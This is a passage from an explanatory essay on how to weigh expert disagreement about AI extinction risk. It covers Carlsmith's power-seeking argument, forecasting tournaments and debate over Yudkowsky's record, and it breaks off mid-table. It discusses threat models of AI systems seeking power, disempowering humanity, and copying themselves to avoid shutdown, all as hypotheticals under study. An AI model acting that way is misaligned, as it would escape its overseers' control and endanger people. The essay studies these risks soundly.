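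Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a claim, and two experts who are each right 70% of the time both tell him it is true.

| How often he expected them to agree | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Always | 70% |
| 90% of the time | 72% |
| 70% of the time | 79% |
| 58% of the time (independent errors) | 84% |
| 45% of the time | 94% |

The two experts in the last row are rivals who usually contradict each other, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two independent strangers. Englander learned so much from concessions for the same reason.

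### Common causes on both sides

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in *Independent Opinions?* (2013), explain how opinions can be linked even when nobody has copied anyone else. People who never speak to each other may still have seen the same evidence, and if it is misleading, it misleads them all. In a companion paper, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), they prove a more modest jury theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

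Condorcet's 98% can fall to about 70% when the judges share evidence that is sometimes misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way on 70% of questions, and each judge is right 75% of the time on those questions but only 25% of the time on the rest. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 judges is right almost exactly when the evidence is good, which is 70% of the time. Adding another thousand judges would not improve on that, but a new kind of evidence might.

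AI researchers' opinions have many common causes besides shared training, sources and professional interests. Researchers work with the same few families of systems, whose everyday failures may make talk of superhuman machines seem silly. They also see new products like ChatGPT at about the same time.

Safety researchers' views are no more independent, since many of them learned the subject from the same handful of authors and depend on the same few funders. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in the field, gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who already worry about the risk are more likely to enter the field, so these estimates were predictably well above those of AI researchers in general. By Barnett's standard, a reader who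 already knows what two or three of the respondents think should hardly change his own estimate on learning that the rest are worried too.

The AI researchers' answers were less predictable. Before 2016, many people assumed that hardly anyone working in AI took the danger seriously, and Etzioni was still writing as if that were the case. Grace argues in the FAQ that, if true, this would have been a strong reason for the public to feel reassured. The surveys removed that reason and changed the views of readers who had relied on the experts' confidence, but they were much less useful to readers who wanted to know whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

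Future survey rounds may be harder to interpret. *AI Risk Skepticism* concludes with ways to make AI researchers less sceptical about the danger. If campaigners persuade researchers with evidence that each of them examines separately, a higher median will be evidence of the danger. The median would rise just as much if campaigners repeated one persuasive argument to everybody, but it would then be weaker evidence, because the researchers' views would have one more cause in common.

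## Forecasters and specialists given the same arguments

Many of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys had thought little about the case for concern. Between 2021 and 2023, the organisers of three projects asked informed people to consider it at greater length, state probabilities and explain them. The participants' estimates mostly did not end up much closer together, which suggests that they did not disagree mainly because some had never heard the arguments.

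### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2010 XiXiDu had wanted a version of the argument into which readers could put their own probabilities. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote something close to that a decade later. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power.
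2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
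6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance of all six is their product. Carlsmith's figures were

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. He called this estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy invited philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report, and published twelve of the reviews. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 1 in 5 million (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Their median, just under 3%, was fairly close to Carlsmith's 5%, but only two of the twelve gave estimates within a factor of two of his.

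Reviewers with the same overall estimate could disagree sharply about the individual premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both estimated the risk at 2%. Wallace gave the first premise only a 10% chance, but he put harmful power-seeking at 95% and disempowerment at 75% if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave the first premise 90% and harmful power-seeking 10%. If both learned for certain that such systems were coming, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of about 17% and the engineer's about 2.5%.

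Some reviewers thought that the format pushes estimates down, because people asked for six separate probabilities tend to avoid extreme ones, and each bit of caution lowers the product. According to a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, ten near-certainties, each marked down to 99%, multiply to only about 90%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave premises that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%.

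Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith had listed the steps to a catastrophe, but he could have listed the steps to a world in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps gets 26% for the outcome, which means a 26% risk if the outcome is catastrophe and a 74% risk if it is safety. This doesn't settle which list to use, but a reader who gets very different answers from the two should not put much trust in either.

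### The superforecasters' ratings

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then had superforecasters rate the same premises. They worked alone at first, later questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and gave final figures in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for most or all of the work. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares their medians with his original estimates.

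| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Harmful power-seeking | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

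The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, giving them a combined probability of 42%, twice his figure. They were less pessimistic than he was about what would happen once badly aligned systems were tempting to deploy, and especially about whether people could stop those systems. Their estimate for the disempowerment premise alone differs from his by a factor of eight.

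When the superforecasters estimated the whole chain directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the premises. Part of that gap may arise because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's own product. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, so their low estimate for the whole chain was partly due to the question's deadline.

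The last premise explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'. Carlsmith regarded it as largely a matter of ethics, on which a forecasting record gives no special authority. But replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities only to 0.5%, a tenth of his.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust raw numbers about such distant events, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. He accepted that if high figures would have raised his estimate, low ones had to reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on how surprising the low figures were. Suppose superforecasters would give estimates well below his 80% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 95% of the time if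 it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, and a reader who put the risk at 10% should drop to about 9%. Carlsmith admitted that he had not written down what he expected beforehand, so nobody can check how much of the result he had already allowed for.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, had already tried to bring specialists and superforecasters together on a larger scale. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that each group had its own claim to know about humanity's future, the domain experts because they knew the subjects and the superforecasters because they had been accurate over short periods.

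The tournament's 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Without the second reward, forecasters would have had little reason to share what they knew. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions.

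Specialists and superforecasters disagreed much more about AI than about other risks, and neither group had persuaded the other much by the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the broader category of an AI catastrophe, they gave 12% and 2.13%. The experts therefore treated extinction as about a quarter as likely as catastrophe, and the superforecasters about a fifth. These similar ratios suggest that the groups disagreed more about whether AI would cause a disaster than about whether anyone would survive it.

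One explanation is that the participants barely engaged with the arguments. Alexander suspected that many of them, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's post agreed, saying that in at least one subgroup "barely any arguing happened". Another participant made almost the opposite complaint, that so many questions about extinction felt like a push poll, a survey meant to plant an idea in people's minds.

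### Eight weeks with the other side

FRI tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the study and recommended many of the concerned participants.

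The sceptics prepared by reading essays by Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. The two groups then argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Each participant also had a call with an opponent every fortnight, in which both summarised the other's position and looked for evidence that would change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

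The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this more narrowly than Carlsmith did, as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
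| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but it remained large when measured in odds. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would still have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned group's view.

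The debate may not have caused even that small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because the public and policymakers had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned learning something about an argument, namely how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

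The participants seemed to understand each other. In a final survey, each side's summary of its opponents' best arguments largely matched what the opponents wrote themselves. The sceptics could explain the case for instrumental convergence, and the concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be hard. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem, though they allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

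A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. At least one side may never have fully understood how the other was framing the problem. Lifland had raised the same choice about Carlsmith's report, between listing what must go right and listing what must go wrong.

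### How much a crux can settle

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes. A crux here is a question that will have an answer fairly soon, usually by 2030, and whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk.

Take a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. She thinks that a certain event has a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and that if it did, she would raise her estimate to 6%. Her present estimate has to be the average of her two possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is:

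1% = 10% × 6% + 90% × x

Solving for x gives about 0.4%, so her estimate should fall to that figure if the event does not happen. Anyone who would raise their estimate of the risk if an event happened should therefore lower it slightly each time the deadline passes without the event.

Rosenberg and colleagues compared cruxes by calculating what share of a person's uncertainty each one could be expected to remove. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it and score 100%. The sceptic's crux above would score about 14%. The median participant's best question scored about 5% in the concerned group and just under 10% among the sceptics.

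They considered about 250 ideas for cruxes and collected forecasts on several dozen. Some popular topics were nearly useless. For example, learning whether AI would push average US growth above 4% a year by 2030 would not change the median member's estimate of existential risk in either group. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimate of existential risk from 0.1% to 1%. Learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

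The sceptics could hardly have expected much larger changes in their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe that she has more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of her expected future estimates would then exceed her present one. The concerned participants could have expected larger changes, but in response to different evidence. They cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power.

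Both groups expected to learn from changes of opinion on their own side. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if they did and 0.02% if they did not. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether highly respected alignment researchers would change their minds. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6% if they did and 32% if they did not.

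Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is a sensible one. Participants might reason that if people whose judgment they trust change their minds, those people have probably seen something important. But the sceptics' median stayed at 0.1% whatever the alignment researchers did, presumably because learning that those researchers had become less worried would only confirm what a sceptic already believed. The concerned participants would respond to the superforecasters, rising to 28% or falling to 17%. So each group relied most on higher-order evidence from people who had so far agreed with it, which is the evidence least likely to bring the two groups together.

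### Explanations that reach beyond 2030

The groups' headline figures differed, but some of their other forecasts were closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, such as AI halving the population or making life miserable, the median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

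The disagreement was therefore partly about time. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. If a sceptic is wrong only about the speed, most of the danger she assigns to later centuries would fall in this one. The size of the gap also depended on how catastrophe was defined. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%. That gap is smaller in relative terms but still large.

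FRI also found differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics generally considered a poor basis for forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* cites an interview in which Ezra Karger, one of the study's researchers, said that the sceptics also saw the world as more resilient.

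One commenter on FRI's summary thought the difference over long arguments came from the positions themselves. Nothing like AGI has ever existed, so a sceptic can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain it step by step. Another replied that this doesn't make the concerned position more likely to be true, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

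Some evidence supports the first commenter's idea. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind nearly 2,000 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, a small difference that covers all topics, not only extinction. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about present facts or values. Evidence could therefore, in principle, settle much of the dispute, though perhaps not soon.

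### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check which group had been more accurate. It found that both had badly underestimated AI progress. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

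| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, giving what happened between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Each of these figures is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The four outcomes are far from independent, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they give a ratio of just under 3, compared with about 65 if the four ratios are multiplied as though the outcomes were independent.

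The experts' lead on AI may reflect a general tendency to expect faster technological progress, rather than special insight. Climate experts and superforecasters both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They forecast a 2024 price of $3.50 per kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both groups expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

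The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that forecasters and specialists did about equally well over all the resolved questions. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so relying on a favourite participant from either group sacrifices a lot of accuracy.

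A single check of this kind can't show whether a group learns from its mistakes. A panel that surveys the same experts year after year, such as FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is better suited to that, because it shows whether they correct themselves after a surprise or keep erring in the same direction.

### From benchmarks to extinction

A concerned reader can argue that the superforecasters' mistake is directly relevant to their low estimates of existential risk. Those estimates depend partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly, which proved wrong for AI within three years. Faster progress also leaves less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, so it is relevant to the later premises of Carlsmith's argument as well as the first.

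The sceptic replies that no test score measures whether people would lose control of AI. Carlsmith's table supports her. The superforecasters already gave the first premise 80%, more than he did. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, the product of their probabilities would rise only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Their figure stays low because they believe people would contain the damage, and the Olympiad result provides very little evidence about that.

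Among the tournament participants in FRI's data, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. This favours the sceptic in one respect, because the concerned group cannot claim that the better forecasters share its fears. But it also removes the usual reason for preferring the superforecasters, which is that their record on other questions shows they are more likely to be right about this one. That record also covers much shorter periods. In one large comparison, questions stayed open for 214 days on average, while a forecast for 2100 made in 2022 covers a period more than a hundred times as long.

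I would not call the score even, though, a careful reader might say, because the mistakes about AI all went one way.

That is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than one did, and then to ask how much one's own risk estimate depends on when it arrives. Wallace's estimate depends heavily on the timing, since he was at 2% mainly because he doubted the first premise. The superforecasters' estimates depend on it very little, according to their own figures.

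### What the failure to agree is worth

The second commenter on FRI's summary responded to the sceptics' steadiness by arguing that if an argument can't move clever people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, that is an extremely strong sign that it is not good enough. The commenter added that the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, while safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, a tempting thing to believe.

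The strength of this evidence depends on how often such people would change their minds if the argument were sound. No sceptic finished above 2%. Suppose that 80 hours of study would bring a sceptic well above 2% in 30% of cases if the argument is sound and in 5% of cases if it is not. If the 11 sceptics judged independently, this result would lower a reader's confidence in the argument from 50% to about 3%. But they shared a forum, a reading list and mostly the same background. If they count as about four independent judges, the reader's confidence falls only to about 25%.

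FRI's recruitment weakens the evidence further. It chose sceptics who had already spent a tournament on these questions and still put the risk below 1%, so anyone easily persuaded was probably no longer in the pool. If a sound argument would move only 10% of the remaining sceptics, the reader ends up at about 45%, barely below where she started. FRI also looked for concerned participants who could present their view well, and such people are unlikely to abandon it in 31 hours.

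The collaboration is therefore poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but better evidence about how persuasive the published arguments are. Those arguments, whether alarming or reassuring, are not enough to make informed people agree when they start with different ideas about how fast the world changes and how far to trust a chain of reasoning. Even after eight weeks of hearing that extinction is hard to bring about, the concerned participants' median estimate was 20%.

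## How far to trust one confident thinker

The Forecasting Research Institute could score its superforecasters and experts because it wrote the questions beforehand and kept every answer. Many people who fear AI have relied much more on one writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose forecasts nobody has collected in full. He recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. On 1 April 2022 he wrote on LessWrong that humanity was almost certain to fail and could at best "die with dignity", by which he meant continuing to do whatever improved the odds. He was serious, though at least one reader took the post for an April Fool's joke.

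Readers disagreed about how certain Yudkowsky was. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had heard second-hand that his figure was 99.99%. Another commenter guessed about 95%, and thought the higher number left out "miracles", meaning the chance that Yudkowsky's own claims were too pessimistic. These are odds of 9,999 to 1 and 19 to 1, which differ by a factor of more than 500.

### Garfinkel's list of old forecasts

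Ben Garfinkel, of the AI governance group GovAI, responded that June on the Effective Altruism Forum with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He put the risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high in its own way. He worried that Yudkowsky's certainty itself was frightening newcomers, since the April post had caused a stir without containing any substantial new argument.

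He supported this with examples of what he saw as dramatic and overconfident views.

| Date | Yudkowsky's view | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and by default cause extinction | It did not arrive |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The team built no such AI |
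| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power could suddenly produce an AI able to take over the world | Unresolved, but progress since then has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |
| Early 2010s | The existing arguments justified about a 50% chance of doom | Unresolved, though many researchers later doubted the sudden takeoff that the arguments relied on |
| 2016 | Theorems about consistent choice show that advanced AI would pursue goals in a dangerous way | Disputed, since critics think the theorems imply little about real systems |

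Garfinkel counted only the first two as clear failures. His sixth example was that Yudkowsky did not seem to have publicly taken this record into account.

### The replies

The most common complaint was that Garfinkel had chosen his examples selectively. He had called them "cherry-picked" himself, and he thought this was fair because Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes. One commenter compared the list to the work of an investigator hired to find every bad thing done by Alice, a woman known for her goodness. A reader who expected the investigator to find worse should think better of Alice afterward.

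Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He made the list from the first examples that came to mind. He then realised that he could not show they were typical, and he did not want to spend the time on a full count. He conceded that the post did too little to support its main claim about deference, and said he might drop the 2016 example.

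Oliver Habryka objected that the two clear failures dated from when Yudkowsky was about 20, and likened them to dumb opinions in a school essay. Yudkowsky had also disowned his early work and, in the 2001 forecast, had called his dates only a guess. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added that Eric Drexler, the main authority on nanotechnology, had predicted a date for it only a few years after Yudkowsky's. Garfinkel answered that few people that age decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. He also thought the old forecast was too similar to the new one to ignore.

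Both have a point. Someone's judgment can improve a great deal between 20 and 40, so a reader can give an early failure less weight. But the reader then has to discount early successes in the same way. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to about AGI from about 2004, when he was roughly 25. Anyone who gives a lot of weight to his judgment at 25 must also give some weight to his judgment at 21.

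Other commenters said Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's successes. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and thought most people with cleaner records had never made big claims. The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that most of the AI safety researchers whose milder opinions Garfinkel cited would not be in the field without Yudkowsky. Many informed people had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views since the 1990s.

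Garfinkel replied with an analogy. Suppose someone in 2020 publicly puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then leads most people to raise their estimates from very low to somewhat higher. This doesn't show that 50% was ever reasonable. Another commenter noted that someone biased towards expecting doom will spend more time looking for its causes, and so is quite likely to find a real one that everyone else has missed. Yudkowsky's early warning is therefore strong evidence that he is good at finding neglected dangers, but much weaker evidence that he can estimate how large they are.

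Several people thought the exercise was a mistake and that readers should judge the arguments directly. Bensinger said no simple experiment can test most claims about AGI, so a reader who disregards the quality of the reasoning ignores most of the available evidence. Garfinkel agreed that people who have studied the debate closely have little use for a track record, which is the case in which arguments screen off their author. He was writing for people who had read only a little, and who also use reputation to decide what to read. One commenter said he would probably have skipped Yudkowsky's next long post, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", if a stranger had written it.

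### What four failures show

Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound forecaster is right on 70% of claims of this kind and an overconfident one on 40%. The sound forecaster is then wrong 30% of the time and the overconfident one 60%, so each wrong claim halves the odds that a forecaster is sound. Each correct claim multiplies those odds by 70/40, or 1.75.

If a reader hears of four failures and nothing else, it is tempting to halve the odds four times, which multiplies them by about 0.06. But if the forecaster made twenty forecasts and the other sixteen were right, the correct factor is

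0.5⁴ × 1.75¹⁶ ≈ 484,

which is strong evidence that he is sound. It takes only five successes to cancel the four failures.

A reader who does not know about the other sixteen forecasts can still ask how the critic found the four failures. A sound forecaster will get at least four of twenty forecasts wrong 89% of the time, and an overconfident one almost always will. A critic who looks for four failures will therefore nearly always find them, and finding them has a likelihood ratio of only about 0.89 for a sound forecaster over an overconfident one.

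| What the reader knows about the four failures | Factor | Probability that he is sound, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| They are the only forecasts he made | 0.06 | 6% |
| A critic searched twenty forecasts for failures and reported four | 0.89 | 47% |
| They are the only failures in twenty forecasts | 484 | 99.8% |

Garfinkel's list is closest to the middle row, because he was looking for Yudkowsky's bad forecasts and did not count the others. The list gives a reader who knew nothing about Yudkowsky very little reason to think him worse than other forecasters. It is more useful to a reader who believed he was hardly ever wrong about technology, because two clear failures on large questions are enough to refute that belief.

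The calculation also wrongly treats the forecasts as independent. Someone who expects all technology to advance quickly will predict both nanotechnology and AI too early for the same reason, so two such failures are little more evidence than one. The same is true of two successes with a common cause.

A forecaster can also be right more often than other people and still be overconfident. Suppose he makes ten difficult predictions, states each with 99% confidence and gets seven right. Many experts would be proud of that record. But if he really had a 99% chance of being right each time, he would get three or more wrong in only about one in 9,000 such sets of ten. He is still worth consulting, but his "99%" is better treated as something like 70%.

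### Why a complete record rarely exists

Nobody has made a full list of Yudkowsky's forecasts, and making one would be a big job. He has written in public since the 1990s, and the book of his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson alone is 741 pages long. Most of his predictions are in ordinary prose, without a probability or a date. He has said that he avoids naming years for AGI because he believes doing so would make his thinking worse.

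People who went through his writing disagreed on how to score it. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI to surpass humanity. One commenter counted this as a failure, but another called it a good forecast, because AGI now seemed likely in the 2020s and nearly everyone else in 1999 would have said that nothing of the kind was in sight.

The debate with Hanson was just as hard to judge. Garfinkel thought Hanson had been closer to right, because Hanson had stressed computing power and data. Paul Christiano, another leading safety researcher, agreed that gradual, widely shared progress fit Hanson's view better, but thought Hanson's predictions of when AI would arrive looked bad. Gwern thought Yudkowsky had won, because a few dozen lines of code, run with enormous computing power, now solve problems in many fields. Bensinger sided with Gwern overall but conceded that Yudkowsky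 had failed to predict the success of deep learning and had underestimated how much computing power AGI would need.

Predictions of extinction pose a further problem, because nobody will be around to credit the forecaster if he is right. One commenter argued that we therefore should not hold the nanotechnology forecast against Yudkowsky, since people can only observe that they have survived. Another replied with a story about two prisoners, one of whom, Eli, is sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute. If the other prisoner starts out 99% confident that Eli is right, her confidence should fall to about 9% after ten minutes without an explosion, because they had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving that long if he was right. The first commenter conceded the point, though he still felt uneasy about a scoring system in which Eli could never have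 won.

Forecasters make it much easier to keep a complete record of their predictions when they write down a probability and a date for each claim before anyone knows the answer. Their critics and admirers then have little room to choose only the examples that suit them.

### Following the direction but not the number

Ngo suggested using Yudkowsky's record to decide which ideas to take seriously, while correcting for his overconfidence. The commenter who had praised Yudkowsky from 2004 onwards similarly advised people to move towards his estimates without adopting them. They might conclude "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom".

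Shah thought the number mattered more than this suggests. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value. A donor who took the 99.99% figure literally would stop funding work on pandemics.

Ngo replied that a donor should divide her money among a few coherent views of the world, roughly according to how much she trusts each, rather than apply anyone's estimates to one question at a time. She should then spend each share on the projects that are best according to that view. He gave Yudkowsky's view a weight of perhaps 15% or 20%. On this approach, whether Yudkowsky says 95% or 99.99% makes hardly any difference, because the share assigned to his view is already fixed. Shah accepted that this was reasonable but pointed out that the shares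 still matter, since lowering a view's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

For a reader who only wants to know how worried to be, a forecast of 99.99% doom is worth very little more than one of 99%. Suppose someone like Yudkowsky would announce near-certain doom 80% of the time if the danger were that great, and 40% of the time if it were not. His announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a reader who started with a 20% probability of doom should move to 33%. Saying 99.99% instead of 99% would add evidence only if he were more likely to choose the higher figure when it was correct.

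Yudkowsky does not ask for deference either. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" he complains that the field needs people who could have written the list without his prompting.

### The 2025 book on divided experts

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book became a New York Times bestseller and was endorsed by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Mark Ruffalo, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). These endorsements partly meet Karnofsky's 2012 objection that the Institute lacked impressive supporters. But publishers print only favourable endorsements, and a person may endorse a book only because he thinks its subject deserves attention.

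The title is nearly the whole thesis. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes the longer version, which covers any group that builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The claim is conditional, so a person who is 90% confident of it but gives only a 50% chance that anyone will build one that way puts the risk by this route at 45%.

Soares, the book's second author, adds less evidence than he seems to. In the argument over Garfinkel's post, a commenter pointed out that Soares had entered the field much later than Yudkowsky, was no less able, and had reached about the same estimate. Someone replied that MIRI was unlikely to have appointed a director who disagreed. Soares had also put the risk above 77% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, so readers of the book knew in advance what he would say.

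In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why other specialists disagree with them. They mainly advise readers to compare the two sides' arguments and treat any explanation of the disagreement as an afterthought. They also offer their own explanation, which is that the division among AI researchers suggests the field is still at a stage like alchemy. In a mature technical field, they write, experts do not disagree this much about how a machine works, and nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe.

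Yudkowsky and Soares add that in most fields, such immaturity would be reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies "grow" their systems through training and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that expert disagreement does not establish their thesis, but they find it more consistent with their view than with the view that AI is a mature field.

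That comparison is too easy, because hardly any of their critics think AI is a mature science. A fairer comparison includes the view that the risk is real but modest. This table gives invented percentages for how likely each pattern of opinion would be if each of three views were true.

| Pattern of expert opinion | Catastrophe nearly certain | Risk real but modest | Risk negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
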